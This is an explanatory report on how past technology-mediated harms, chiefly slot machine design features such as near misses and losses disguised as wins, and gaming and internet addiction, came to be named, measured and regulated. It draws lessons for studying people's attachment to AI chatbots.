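# How long it took to name and measure past technology-mediated harms, and lessons for AI attachment

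## What it means to name and measure a harm

A technology-mediated harm is harm to a person that arises through the use or design of a technology. People have complained of such harms from gambling machines, the internet, video games, social media and, more recently, chatbots used for friendship, romance or comfort. Years can pass between the first complaints and an agreed count of the people affected, while researchers, companies and officials argue over what the harm is and whether it exists.

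The term "internet addiction", for example, reportedly dates from 1995, when the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted satirical criteria for the disorder to a psychology bulletin board, according to the British magazine The Psychologist. Other researchers soon proposed serious criteria, modelled on those for pathological gambling. Yet a 2023 review, *Impairments of Sociocognitive Functions in Individuals with Behavioral Addictions*, could still cite no established diagnostic criteria for excessive internet use outside gaming.

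How long did each step take for older technologies, and why were some steps so slow? Could anyone at the time have told the sound early warnings from the false alarms? The answers are relevant to people who have become attached to AI chatbots, and to what kind of monitoring might help name and measure any harm to them sooner.

### Six milestones

A milestone is a datable step in the recognition of a harm. Six of them recur across the technologies.

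| Milestone | What counts | What dates it |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Someone describes particular people whom the technology appears to have harmed | The earliest known case report, news story, letter or forum post |
| Name | Someone coins a term for the harm and other people take it up | The earliest known text that contains the term |
| Scale | Researchers produce a set of questionnaire items whose answers combine into a score | The publication that gives the items and the results of a trial on respondents |
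| Official recognition | A health authority or a diagnostic manual accepts the harm in writing | The date of adoption or of entry into force |
| Population survey | Researchers estimate how common the harm is from a sample that represents a whole population | The dates of the fieldwork or, failing those, of publication |
| Design rule | A law, regulation or binding standard limits what the product may do | The date of enactment or of entry into force |

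Some of these dates are more certain than others. A statute has a recorded date, but a first report is only the earliest that anyone has found, and an older one may turn up. Official recognition also has different levels, such as a full diagnosis, a listing for further study or a public health warning, so its date means little unless the level is given.

The milestones need not occur in the order shown in the table. Goldberg's name for internet addiction began as a joke, when nobody had established that such a disorder existed. In 2014 a research group published a population survey that put the prevalence of internet addiction at 2.1%, although no diagnostic manual included it. A regulator can also restrict a product feature before psychiatrists agree on what it does to people.

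### The two manuals

Official recognition of a mental disorder usually means an entry in one of two reference works. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all kinds of diseases and causes of death. National health statistics and many hospital payments use its codes. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which covers only mental disorders and lists the criteria for diagnosing each.

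Gaming disorder is an official diagnosis in the ICD but not in the DSM. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on gaming disorder, a category can enter the ICD only if it is useful for the classification's purposes and there is sufficient evidence that the condition exists. Gaming disorder met both requirements for the eleventh revision, ICD-11. In the DSM's fifth edition, published in 2013, gambling disorder became the first officially recognised addiction that involves no substance, but internet gaming disorder went into a section for conditions that need more research, according to *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*.

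An entry in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) does not by itself produce statistics. The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 in May 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. By May 2024, 132 member states and areas were at some stage of introducing it, but only 14 had begun to collect or report data with its codes, according to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* page.

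The DSM's latest version is a text revision from 2022. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (January 2026) set out plans for a successor with a new name, the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual, and more attention to how symptoms interfere with work, daily activities and relationships.

### Calculating a lag

A lag is the number of years between two milestones. If a harm is named in 2001 and the first scale for it appears in 2006, the lag from name to scale is five years. The difficulty is in choosing the dates. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long medical research takes to benefit patients and found few of them comparable. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, but each covered a different part of the process. One of the three was a sum of lags from separate studies,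 including one that ranged from 6 to 13 years. Because of that range alone, the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years.

A lag needs a stated start and end. For gaming disorder, the lag is almost three years longer if it ends when the ICD revision took effect rather than when it was adopted. The timing of ICD revisions also explains part of any lag to official recognition. The seventh revision took effect in 1958, the eighth in 1968, the ninth in 1979, the tenth in 1993 and the eleventh in 2022. A harm that surfaced in the mid-1990s therefore had to wait more than a quarter of a century for the next revision, however good the evidence. WHO can add codes between revisions, but when it did so for COVID-19 it was responding to an emergency.

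When a milestone has not yet been reached, we can calculate only a minimum lag. Internet addiction was named in 1995, and as of December 2026 neither manual contains a general diagnosis of it, so the lag from name to diagnosis is at least 31 years. Statisticians call such a figure right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event occurred.

Averages are misleading when some lags are censored, meaning that the milestone has not yet been reached. Suppose three harms took 10 years, 12 years and at least 31 years to reach some milestone. Leaving out the unfinished case gives an average of 11 years, which is far too short, and counting it as 31 gives just under 18, which is still too short. The median is safer here because it is 12 however long the third case takes. A censored lag may also never end, because the sceptics may be right that there was no separate disorder to recognise,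 so a long wait does not prove that somebody was negligent.

### How researchers build a scale

Emotional dependence is a construct, a defined psychological quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from answers to several questions. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) describes how to build such a measure in nine steps, summarized below.

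Researchers first define the construct and check that no existing scale is adequate. They then write at least twice as many items as they plan to keep, drawing on earlier literature and interviews with people who have had the experience. Five to seven experts judge whether the items cover the construct. In each round of testing, 5 to 15 respondents answer the questions aloud and explain how they understood each one.

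Researchers then give the surviving items to a larger sample. A rule of thumb is ten people per item, or 200 to 300 in all. They use factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for groups of items whose answers vary together. People who agree with "The chatbot calms me down" may tend to agree with "I turn to the chatbot when I am upset", while their answers to "I lose track of time with the chatbot" vary with another group of items. The analysis attributes each group to an unobserved factor and gives every item a loading, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the item and the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.30 means 9%. Boateng and colleagues regard loadings below 0.30 as inadequate and recommend keeping items at 0.40 or above. Researchers should then test the grouping on new respondents,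 though some skip this step. The analysis doesn't name the factors, so researchers choose names such as "withdrawal" themselves.

A reliable scale gives consistent results. Researchers check this by giving the same people the scale again some weeks later, or by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the items correlate more strongly. Many accept an alpha of 0.70, though 0.80 or more is better. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.81, and twenty items with the same average correlation give about 0.90.

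Validity is the degree to which a scale measures what it is named for, and it is much harder to show than reliability. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct and agree less with measures of different constructs. They should also separate groups already known to differ, such as patients and non-patients, and predict later outcomes.

A scale can do well on most of these criteria and still measure no illness. *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2020) satirically adapted well-known scales of social media addiction, replacing references to Facebook or social media with "spending time with friends". In a sample of 807 people, the items formed three factors, and scores were stable over four weeks (correlations of 0.72 to 0.86) and correlated in plausible directions with personality and risk-taking. A scoring rule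 common in the social media literature classified 69% of the sample as addicted to their friends. Much of that figure comes from the rule itself, which counts "neither agree nor disagree" as a symptom, so a respondent who chose that answer throughout would be classified as addicted.

### From a score to a case

To count cases, researchers set a cut-off, a score above which a person counts as affected. Two figures describe how well it works: sensitivity, the share of affected people who score above it, and specificity, the share of unaffected people who score below it. What a survey reader wants to know is something else, the chance that a person above the cut-off really has the condition. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is:

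positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 1% of a group of 10,000 people have a disorder, a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity will correctly identify 99 of the 100 affected people, but it will also wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 unaffected people. Half of the positives are therefore wrong. In *The diagnostic pitfalls of surveys*, Maraz, Király and Demetrovics use this example to warn against reading survey scores as diagnoses, and real scales are less accurate. They calculate that about one in four positives on a widely used compulsive buying scale is genuine.

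The estimate that 9 in 100 positive results on an internet addiction scale are genuine cases is probably too low. It combines a specificity of 82.4%, from a sample of people seeking treatment, with the 2.1% prevalence from the 2014 survey, which used the same scale. But a scale that wrongly flagged 17.6% of unaffected people could hardly have produced a prevalence of 2.1% in the general population, unless the survey applied a stricter cut-off. More likely, the error rate among people seeking treatment does not apply to the general population. Researchers therefore need to test a cut-off in the kind of group they plan to use it on.

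The other difficulty is that a questionnaire item can record a feeling but leave out its consequences. An invented example is "I feel uneasy on days when I cannot talk to the chatbot." A retired man who lives alone strongly agrees. He chats for half an hour each evening, sleeps well and sees his daughter on Sundays. A younger man who has missed shifts at work and twice tried to stop also strongly agrees. WHO's definition of gaming disorder, by contrast, requires significant impairment in some important area of life, normally over at least 12 months. One definition of behavioural addiction, summarised in *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, goes further. It excludes behaviour that another disorder explains, that the person has wilfully chosen, that is intense but causes no impairment or distress, or that serves as a way of coping. The retired man would not meet this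 definition. The younger man might not either if he uses the chatbot to cope, so whether he counts as addicted depends on the definition used.

### Attachment, companionship, dependence and addiction

Defining the construct has been especially awkward for chatbots, because several everyday words overlap. "Attachment" has the most exact meaning. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby took up the word in 1958 to replace "dependency", and it refers to a bond with one specific individual. In classic attachment theory such a bond has four functions, which Carli, Alì and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment networks in young adults*, list as follows:

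- proximity seeking: wanting to be close to the person;
- separation protest: distress when the person is absent;
- safe haven: turning to the person for comfort and protection in times of stress;
- secure base: being able to explore unfamiliar things because the person is there to come back to.

Only a relationship that serves all four is a full-blown attachment, and for romantic partners that usually takes up to two years.

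Companionship, which means enjoying someone's company, is simpler than attachment. Carli and colleagues found a difference between the two when they asked 405 young Italians whom they relied on for each function. Out of a maximum of 15, friends averaged 11.3 for proximity seeking but only 5.6 for separation protest. Mothers averaged 2.6 for proximity seeking and 9.7 for secure base.

Writers on AI often use "attachment" more loosely. *Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) defines it as a one-way emotional bond that people form through direct interaction with an AI, and reports that other scholars object and want to keep the classic definition. The classic definition has the practical advantage of giving researchers four separate things to look for, and a user who misses a chatbot has shown only one of them.

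Emotional dependence is reliance on a person or product to regulate one's feelings, and it is not in itself a disorder. Researchers have to distinguish it from confiding and from practical reliance. Under the coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describing a trauma or praising the AI's intellect does not by itself count as attachment, and relying on the AI for tasks or decisions is a separate category. Users may mean something else by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 called themselves dependent. Existing scales did not classify those 74, as a group, as dependent. When participants explained the word, they described constant use, efficiency, handing over tasks and a resulting loss of skills. Several of the scales measured something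 closer to craving or emotional need, so the mismatch does not show whether the scales or the participants were wrong.

Problematic use is use that a person cannot control and continues despite harm to other parts of life. Problematic use and an emotional bond can each occur without the other. Addiction is a narrower and more contested concept. One influential model, described in *Addiction spectrum disorder*, requires six components: the activity dominates the person's life, alters mood, must increase to have the same effect, brings withdrawal symptoms when it stops, causes conflict, and resumes after attempts to quit. Hours of use alone are not enough to establish addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) acknowledges that addiction has no consensus definition and that critics see too little evidence that chatbot addiction has impaired people's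 lives.

### Measuring the person and measuring the product

A person-level measure records a user's behaviour, feelings or symptoms, even when the data are telemetry, the usage records that a product collects automatically. A product-level measure records what the machine or service does, whoever uses it, such as how often a slot machine shows a losing result that looks close to a jackpot, or how often a chatbot urges a departing user to stay. Engineers can take product-level measurements before anyone has come to harm and without agreement on a diagnosis, but these measurements cannot show by themselves that a feature hurts people. A high score on a person-level measure may reveal little about the product, since a person may use a chatbot heavily because they were already lonely.

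An experiment can test whether a product's design affects users' attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users and asked the users each week how sad they felt when the conversation ended. Relationship-seeking AI increased that sadness, along with the study's other markers of attachment. Because the researchers, not the users, chose the setting, the increase is evidence about the product. It does not show whether the added attachment harmed users, and the paper notes that growing attachment is not necessarily a cause for concern.

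## Gambling machines: from diagnosing the gambler to measuring the machine

Gambling has a longer record of measurements of both people and products than any other technology-mediated harm. Psychiatrists made problem gambling an official diagnosis in 1980. Three years later, slot machine makers were arguing before a Nevada regulator about what a new type of machine would show players. Researchers took much longer to measure how such displays affect people, and some of their results are still disputed.

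### Diagnosing the gambler

Gamblers Anonymous, a self-help fellowship modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous, first met in Los Angeles in 1957. No diagnostic manual recognised pathological gambling until 23 years later, when the American Psychiatric Association classed it as a disorder of impulse control in DSM-III, the third edition of its manual.

In 1987, Henry Lesieur and Sheila Blume published the South Oaks Gambling Screen, which they had developed with hospital patients and members of Gamblers Anonymous. Nine of its 20 scored items concern where the person got money to gamble or to pay gambling debts, and a score of five or more marks a "probable pathological gambler". The screen did well in clinics, but in surveys of the general public, where few people have the condition, false positives made it overestimate the number of pathological gamblers. The original version also covered the respondent's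 whole life, so someone who had given up gambling years earlier could still count as a case.

Jackie Ferris and Harold Wynne designed the Problem Gambling Severity Index, published in Canada in 2001, for surveys of the general population. Its nine questions cover the past 12 months and give a score of up to 27. A score of eight or more indicates problem gambling, and one to seven indicates low or moderate risk. In 2013, DSM-5 moved gambling to the addictions. It also dropped illegal acts such as theft from the criteria and lowered the threshold for diagnosis from five of ten criteria to four of nine.

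Later research turned to harm below the diagnostic threshold. In 2016 Matthew Browne and colleagues estimated that problem gamblers accounted for only about 15% of gambling harm in the Australian state of Victoria. The rest fell on people with low or moderate scores, who each suffer less but are far more numerous. Critics, including Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King, replied that such estimates count minor consequences, like having less money for other pleasures, as harm.

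All these instruments describe the gambler, and a score of eight does not show whether the person plays slot machines or bets on horses. But the game may matter. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) cites observational studies in which machine players sought treatment sooner after they began gambling than other gamblers did. Either the machines do more damage or they attract people who were already more vulnerable. Questionnaires about the gambler cannot show which explanation is right without some knowledge of what the machines do.

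### Virtual reels and clustering

On a mechanical slot machine, the reels determined the result. A typical reel had 22 stops, the positions in which it could come to rest. Three reels gave 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 combinations, so a jackpot had to come up at least once in every 10,648 plays on average. This limited the prize a casino could afford.

*Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) describes how a patent granted to Inge Telnaes in 1984 removed the limit. In Telnaes's design, a computer draws a random number to pick a stop on a virtual reel, which is a list in the machine's memory that can be much longer than the physical reel. The physical reel only displays the result, by turning to the matching position. The patent describes a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

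In one game with a 64-stop virtual reel, a high-paying symbol called Double 7 occupies 2 of the 22 positions on the first physical reel but only 2 of the 64 virtual stops. A player watching the reel would put the symbol's chance at 9.1%, when it is actually 3.1%. The gap widens when reels combine. If all three reels had this layout, three Double 7s would look like a 1-in-1,331 event but would happen only once in 32,768 spins, about 25 times less often.

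Virtual reels do not by themselves create extra near misses. For that, designers used clustering, which means giving many virtual stops to the blanks on either side of a jackpot symbol. Harrigan illustrates it with part of a real reel that had 72 virtual stops. The jackpot symbol has only one of them, number 29. The blank just above it has five (24 to 28), and so does the blank just below it (30 to 34). The machine's window shows the payline, where winning symbols must land, and also the positions directly above and below it. Since the computer picks each of the 72 stops equally often, there are three ways for the jackpot symbol to appear next to or on the payline:

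- If the computer picks stop 29, the symbol lands on the payline. This happens 1 time in 72.
- If it picks any stop from 24 to 28, the upper blank lands on the payline and the symbol shows just below it. This happens 5 times in 72.
- If it picks any stop from 30 to 34, the lower blank lands on the payline and the symbol shows just above it. This also happens 5 times in 72.

The player therefore sees the jackpot symbol next to the payline ten times as often as on it. With one virtual stop for each blank, the ratio would be two to one. Clustering multiplies the near misses by five but leaves the chance of hitting the symbol at 1 in 72.

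The effect is larger across a whole machine. If all three reels had this layout, then for every jackpot there would be 30 spins with two jackpot symbols on the payline and the third just above or below it, compared with six if each blank had a single stop. The machine can do this without cheating in the ordinary sense, because every stop is random and the regulator has approved the payout odds.

### The Nevada hearings

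The Nevada State Gaming Control Board considered virtual reels in 1983 at the request of Elsinore, a casino company. Elsinore had been testing 44 nickel machines with 88 virtual stops per reel at the Four Queens in Las Vegas for almost three months. Elsinore's president, Bob Maxey, explained that longer reels made it possible to offer nickel players a $2,500 jackpot, and that video machines could already do the same.

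Rival manufacturers objected, in transcripts that Harrigan quotes. Colin Foster of Casino Electronics had seen the $2,500 jackpot at the Four Queens, assumed the casino had made a mistake, and told a visiting relative to play that machine. He told the Board that the company owed them their money back. Alan Maiss, president of Bally's Nevada distributor, conceded in a letter that there was probably nothing wrong with the electronics, but objected that a reel with four sevens that plays as if it had one misleads the player. Ray Pike, counsel for the manufacturer IGT, was worried that jackpot symbols appeared above or below the payline far more often than the computer would select them, and said, "I think it is false advertising."

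The objectors had commercial reasons to resist a competitor's machine, and they were open about their interest in building their own. Maiss added that Bally would develop the concept if the Board approved it. Pike said IGT would "certainly" want to offer phantom symbols if the rules allowed, because the symbols were a competitive advantage. Bally first owned the Telnaes patent, and IGT later acquired it. Still, the objectors described the display accurately, and anyone with the reel layout could have checked their description without a psychological study.

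The Board approved virtual reels unanimously. Pike had been assured that Elsinore's machines did not show jackpot symbols beside the payline disproportionately often. Board member Hyte saw "a perception problem, not necessarily a deception problem", and thought video machines already on the market were worse. He also opposed posting the odds on machines, partly because this would take away their mystery and excitement.

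The Nevada Gaming Commission considered near misses again in 1988 and 1989, in a case against Universal Distributing. Universal's machines first determined whether a spin had won. If it had lost, the software chose a losing combination from a table to display, often one with high-paying symbols on the payline. The Commission ruled this second step unacceptable and made Universal refit all its machines. Under the state's new rule, a machine "must not make a variable secondary decision which affects the result shown".

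During the same hearings Ed Allen, head of Nevada's gaming laboratory, testified that other manufacturers also clustered blanks around jackpot symbols. Commissioner Lewis said that near misses were present in "nearly every machine that's on the floor of every casino" in the state and hoped that nobody would tinker with them. The Board's lawyer defended the near misses as a by-product of larger jackpots. Harrigan shows that this was wrong, since a rule requiring a single blank stop beside each paying symbol would have allowed long virtual reels without the extra near misses. The Board had heard in 1983 that Elsinore's machines lacked these extra near misses.

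The Commission thus regulated how the machine arrived at its display, but not how often near misses appeared. Ontario's 2007 draft standards followed Nevada in banning secondary decisions, but also limited a jackpot symbol to an average of 12 appearances beside the payline for each appearance on it. The 72-stop reel would have met this limit with its ratio of ten to one. Australia and New Zealand's national standards prohibited misleading displays and gave an improper near miss as their example.

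### Do near misses keep people playing?

In 1953, before slot machines had virtual reels, the psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that almost hitting the jackpot makes a person more likely to play again, and that this reward costs the machine's owner nothing. A near miss in a game of skill gives the player some reason to continue, because they may be improving, but on a slot machine it doesn't help predict the next spin.

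Experiments on whether near misses make people play longer have given mixed results. According to Harrigan's review, Strickland and Grote found in 1967 that they did, but Reid did not find this in a similar study in 1986. Côté and colleagues found the effect on real video lottery terminals in 2003. Three years later, Ghezzi, Wilson and Porter ran three experiments with simulated slot machines and called the effect "either terribly elusive or overstated". Their participants played for points and, in two of the experiments, won 40% of the time, far more often than on a real machine. Near misses may prolong play most at an intermediate rate. In a roulette study, people persisted longer when 30% of results were near misses, while rates of zero and 45% gave similar, lower persistence. Reid had suggested that near misses would lose their effect if they happened too often.

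Feelings and bodily reactions show a more consistent pattern. Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 experiments and observational studies published up to 2015, 41 of which dealt with near misses. In 10 of the 11 studies that measured skin conductance, near misses produced large responses. Skin conductance, a standard sign of arousal, rises when people sweat slightly. Nine studies found that near misses affected people's motivation to play or their persistence. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to estimate a single effect size.

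*When Loss Rewards* (Foxall and Sigurdsson, 2012) describes a 2009 experiment by Clark and colleagues showing that a near miss can be unpleasant and still make people want to keep playing. Participants played a simplified slot machine with two reels. Either the player or the computer picked one of six icons on the left reel, and then the right reel spun. A match paid a small cash prize, and a result one position away counted as a near miss. Brain scans showed that near misses activated some of the same reward-related areas as wins. Players who had picked their own icon rated near misses as less pleasant than complete misses, but said near misses made them want to keep playing more. Choosing the icon did not change the odds, but it may have given players a sense of control.

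The strongest challenge to the near-miss theory came in 2019 from Jeffrey Pisklak, Joshua Yong and colleagues at the University of Alberta. They tested people and animals and could not reproduce the faster play that the theory predicts, according to *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling* (Willis, 2019). They also reviewed the earlier literature and found problems and inconsistencies. Pisklak did not rule out that players could be exploited by other means, and called for further tests, particularly with problem gamblers.

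These findings are compatible if near misses make people excited or eager without reliably making them play more. A person can say "I want another go" and then stop, and a brain scan does not show whether they did. By 2019 there was fairly good evidence that near misses are arousing, but not that they prolong gambling. Many of the older experiments also used a different kind of near miss from the one clustering produces in casinos. They showed two winning symbols and then a different third symbol on the payline, whereas clustering puts the jackpot symbol above or below the payline.

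If near misses do not prolong play, banning clustering may do little to reduce gambling problems. But Maiss's complaint in 1983 was that the display gave players a false picture of their chances, which would still be a reason to regulate it.

### Losses disguised as wins

Machines that let players bet on many lines at once, both straight and zigzag, introduced a different feature. A small prize on one line triggers winning sounds and animations even if it is less than the total bet. Older machines sometimes had three or five paylines, but video slots with many more spread in Australia in the early 1990s and in American casinos from about 1996, when WMS Gaming released *Reel 'Em In*.

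The first experiment on such results came about 14 years after that American release. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) describes a player who bets five credits on each of 15 lines. At five cents a credit, the 75-credit spin costs $3.75. Three matching symbols on one line pay 25 credits, or $1.25. The machine is silent after a spin that pays nothing, but after this one it outlines the symbols, counts up the credits with a chime and shows 25 in a box labelled "win", even though the player has lost 50 credits, or $2.50.

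The researchers used freedom of information law to obtain the design documents for the game, *Lucky Larry's Lobstermania*, and analysed all 259,440,000 possible outcomes. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses | Share of celebrated spins that lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 0% |
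| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% | 51% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% | 56% |

With 15 lines in play, nearly a third of all spins end in celebration, and more than half of those celebrations follow a loss. Researchers could measure this from the machine's design alone. They can count what a chatbot does in a similar way, but they have to sample its replies because nobody can list them all.

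The figures also depend on how people bet. *The maximum rewards at the minimum price* (Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) uses a miniature game with 36 possible outcomes to show why. On any single line, four of the 36 outcomes pay, and together they return 33 of the 36 credits bet. When a player buys all five lines, 18 of the 36 outcomes pay something, but only five of these are real wins. The other 13 return less than the five credits staked. Over all 36 outcomes, the player bets 180 credits and gets back 165. The machine returns 91.7% of the money in both cases, but with five lines it celebrates one spin in two instead of one in nine. In an earlier interview study, many Australian players said they usually bet the minimum number of credits on the maximum number of lines, which keeps the cost per line low and the celebrations frequent.

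To see how the body reacts to these outcomes, Dixon and colleagues recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year. Each received $200 to put into a real *Lobstermania* machine and bet on all 15 lines for two 15-minute sessions. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance after every spin. Among the 40 students with usable data, the average response to disguised losses did not differ significantly from the response to real wins, and both were larger than the response to ordinary losses.

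Heart rate, however, differed somewhat between real wins and disguised losses. The heart slows briefly when a person takes in something unusual, and among the 39 students with usable recordings, it slowed most after real wins. The experiment also had limits. A brief rise in skin conductance does not show that someone has a gambling problem, and the students were novices who were not risking their own money, though they could earn up to $20 extra depending on their results. The researchers chose novices because experienced gamblers might already have learned to respond to the sounds.

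A later experiment, discussed in Clark and Sharman's *Commentary on Dixon et al (2014)*, tested 102 regular gamblers, 22 of whom were high-risk or problem gamblers. Each played 250 spins on a single-line game and 250 on a 20-line game. A two-credit payout was a real win on the single-line game, which cost one credit a spin, but a loss disguised as a win on the 20-line game, which cost 20. People usually pause slightly after a reward before pressing the button again, and the players did so after this payout on both games. They overestimated how often they had won on the 20-line game and overwhelmingly preferred it. The high-risk group also found it more absorbing.

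Clark and Sharman point out that this does not prove disguised losses caused the preference, since the 20-line game also had higher bets and larger jackpots. A fairer comparison would need a more artificial game, which critics could dismiss as unrealistic. The participants' average age was 61, well above the age at which gambling problems usually begin. Disguised losses also occur in other games, such as roulette, where a player who covers several numbers can win on one and lose money overall.

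The evidence that disguised losses mislead people is more consistent than the evidence that near misses prolong play. In the review by Barton and colleagues, players generally overestimated how much they were winning by more when there were more disguised losses, and the sounds and visuals appeared to drive the effect. But the review included only 11 studies of disguised losses, nine of them Canadian. Designers seem to have understood this earlier. Dixon and colleagues quote Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming, whom the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll had interviewed: "Positive reinforcement hides loss."

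### Norway removes its machines

Laboratory experiments can isolate a feature but last only minutes. Norway provided a much larger test of blunter measures when its government stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed the machines from the market a year later. The state operator, Norsk Tipping, later introduced machines that required a player card and enforced loss limits.

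In a 2009 study in the *Journal of Gambling Studies*, Ingeborg Lund compared machine players before and after the removal. Afterwards, fewer of them gambled, they gambled less often, and they had fewer gambling problems. Other games had therefore not fully replaced the machines, at least in the short term.

Norway's removal of its machines had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the result, and the banknote ban had already reduced play. The result also gives little guidance on design, because the removal eliminated near misses, disguised losses, speed and easy availability all at once, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. It does count against the view that people with gambling problems will find another outlet whatever a government does to the product.

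### Britain's rules for online slots

Britain left the games on the market and changed their design. In February 2021 the Gambling Commission (2021) announced rules that online operators had to implement by 31 October. It started with slots because they have features that make play more intense and so increase the risk to players. Slots also had by far the highest average losses per player of any online gambling product. The rules banned:

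- spins faster than 2.5 seconds;
- autoplay, which starts new spins without the player pressing a button;
- features that speed up play or give an illusion of control, such as "slam stops", which let a player halt the reels early;
- sounds or images that suggest a win when the return is equal to or below the stake.

The last rule bans the celebration in the *Lobstermania* example. Operators also had to show players their time spent and net winnings or losses during a session. A tester can check any of these requirements on the game itself.

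The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared operators' data for the six months before and after the changes. The share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. But the average number of sessions per month rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million, so the number of long sessions per month rose by about 6.1%. The share fell because shorter sessions increased more. This is compatible with people stopping earlier, and also with more play by new or occasional players who would never have stayed for an hour.

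Some other figures moved in the intended direction. The share of active accounts that lost more than £1,000 in a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%, but the share losing more than £50 barely changed, from 26.7% to 26.6%. Bets above £2 fell from 3.9% to 3.3% of spins, which suggests that players did not compensate for slower games by betting more. Total spins still rose, from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion. In surveys, the share of online slot players who reported a gambling "binge" in the previous 12 months was 33% in September 2021, 25% in December and 33% again in March 2022. Each sample had only about 270 to 330 people, and some or all of each 12-month period came before the rules.

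The assessment had no comparison group, and several other things changed at the same time. Some operators had already removed the banned features, so the "before" period included games that complied with the new rules. Some had also introduced their own maximum stakes, and the pandemic was still affecting where and how people gambled. Officials could not measure any effect on the rate of problem gambling because the 2018 and 2021 health surveys used different methods. Since the rules came in as a package, the effect of the ban on celebrating losses cannot be isolated. The Commission concluded that play had become less intense. The figures support that for the average session, but they do not establish that harm fell.

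The Gambling Commission extended the approach to other online products anyway. From 17 January 2025, it banned autoplay, speed-up features and celebrations of losses in these products, and required each online casino game, other than poker between players, to last at least five seconds (Gambling Commission, *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025*). Limits on online slot stakes followed, capping how much a player can lose on one spin, whatever the screen shows. The £5 limit for all adults took effect on 9 April 2025, and the £2 limit for those aged 18 to 24 on 21 May (Gambling Commission, *Online slots stake limit guidance*).

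In the first quarter of 2026, there were 12% fewer sessions over an hour than a year earlier, while total sessions rose by 18%, according to AlienWP's *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026*, which relays the Commission's data. This time the number of long sessions fell as well as their share. The 2021 slot rules were in force in both quarters, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. The stake limits took effect between the two quarters and are a more plausible cause, though operators may have made other changes too.

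Players' losses have continued to grow. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino yield, the money operators keep after paying out winnings, rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the 2025/26 financial year. The rise could come from an increase in the number of players, without more harm per player, and yield does not show how losses are distributed. A fuller evaluation by the research organisation NatCen covers the stake limits, and the Gambling Commission expected its first insights by the end of 2026.

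Physical machines are getting some of the same restrictions later. In October 2026 the Commission confirmed standards for new Category B machines, which are higher-stake machines that include those in casinos and betting shops. From June 2027 these must offer time and loss limits, display the player's net position and have no turbo or slam-stop features, according to *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026). *Personal limits to be mandatory in new gaming machine standards* (Evans, 2026) adds that the machines must alert staff in real time. Machines already in use are exempt.

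## Problematic internet use and gaming disorder

To measure problems with video games and internet use, researchers usually reworded the psychiatric criteria for pathological gambling. This gave them questionnaires quickly, before they had agreed on what the new problem was or how it differed from enthusiasm. WHO's member states did not adopt gaming disorder as a diagnosis until 2019, more than 35 years after the first case reports.

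### Arcade players and computer hobbyists

Companies began selling video games in the early 1970s, and the first clinical reports of harm followed about ten years later. *A history and overview of videogame addiction* (Griffiths and Pontes, 2020) traces them to Ross, Finestone and Lavin of Duke University's medical centre, who described three cases of "Space Invaders obsession" in men who had recently committed to marriage. The three researchers placed the cause in the men's lives rather than in the game, suggesting that the men played to handle their anger about the commitment and that losing to the aliens every time relieved their guilt (quoted in Tedium, 2021).

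In 1983 two school counsellors, Soper and Miller, made what may be the first reference to video game addiction. They described pupils who played compulsively, lost interest in other activities, mixed mainly with other addicts and got symptoms such as the shakes when they tried to stop. Therapists later reported that cognitive behavioural therapy had helped a few such patients. But this early evidence came from observation and case studies, mostly of teenage boys at coin-operated arcade machines, and could not show how many players had the problem.

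Margaret Shotton's *Computer Addiction?* (1989) was the first systematic study. Shotton used national publicity to find people who considered themselves dependent on computers. The review of the book in Cassell, Washbrook and Eliasz (1990), *Book reviews*, says there were 106 of them, while Griffiths and Pontes say 127. She gave them a battery of psychological tests, compared them with control groups of computer owners and non-owners, and interviewed their partners. The average dependent was a well-educated man of about 30.

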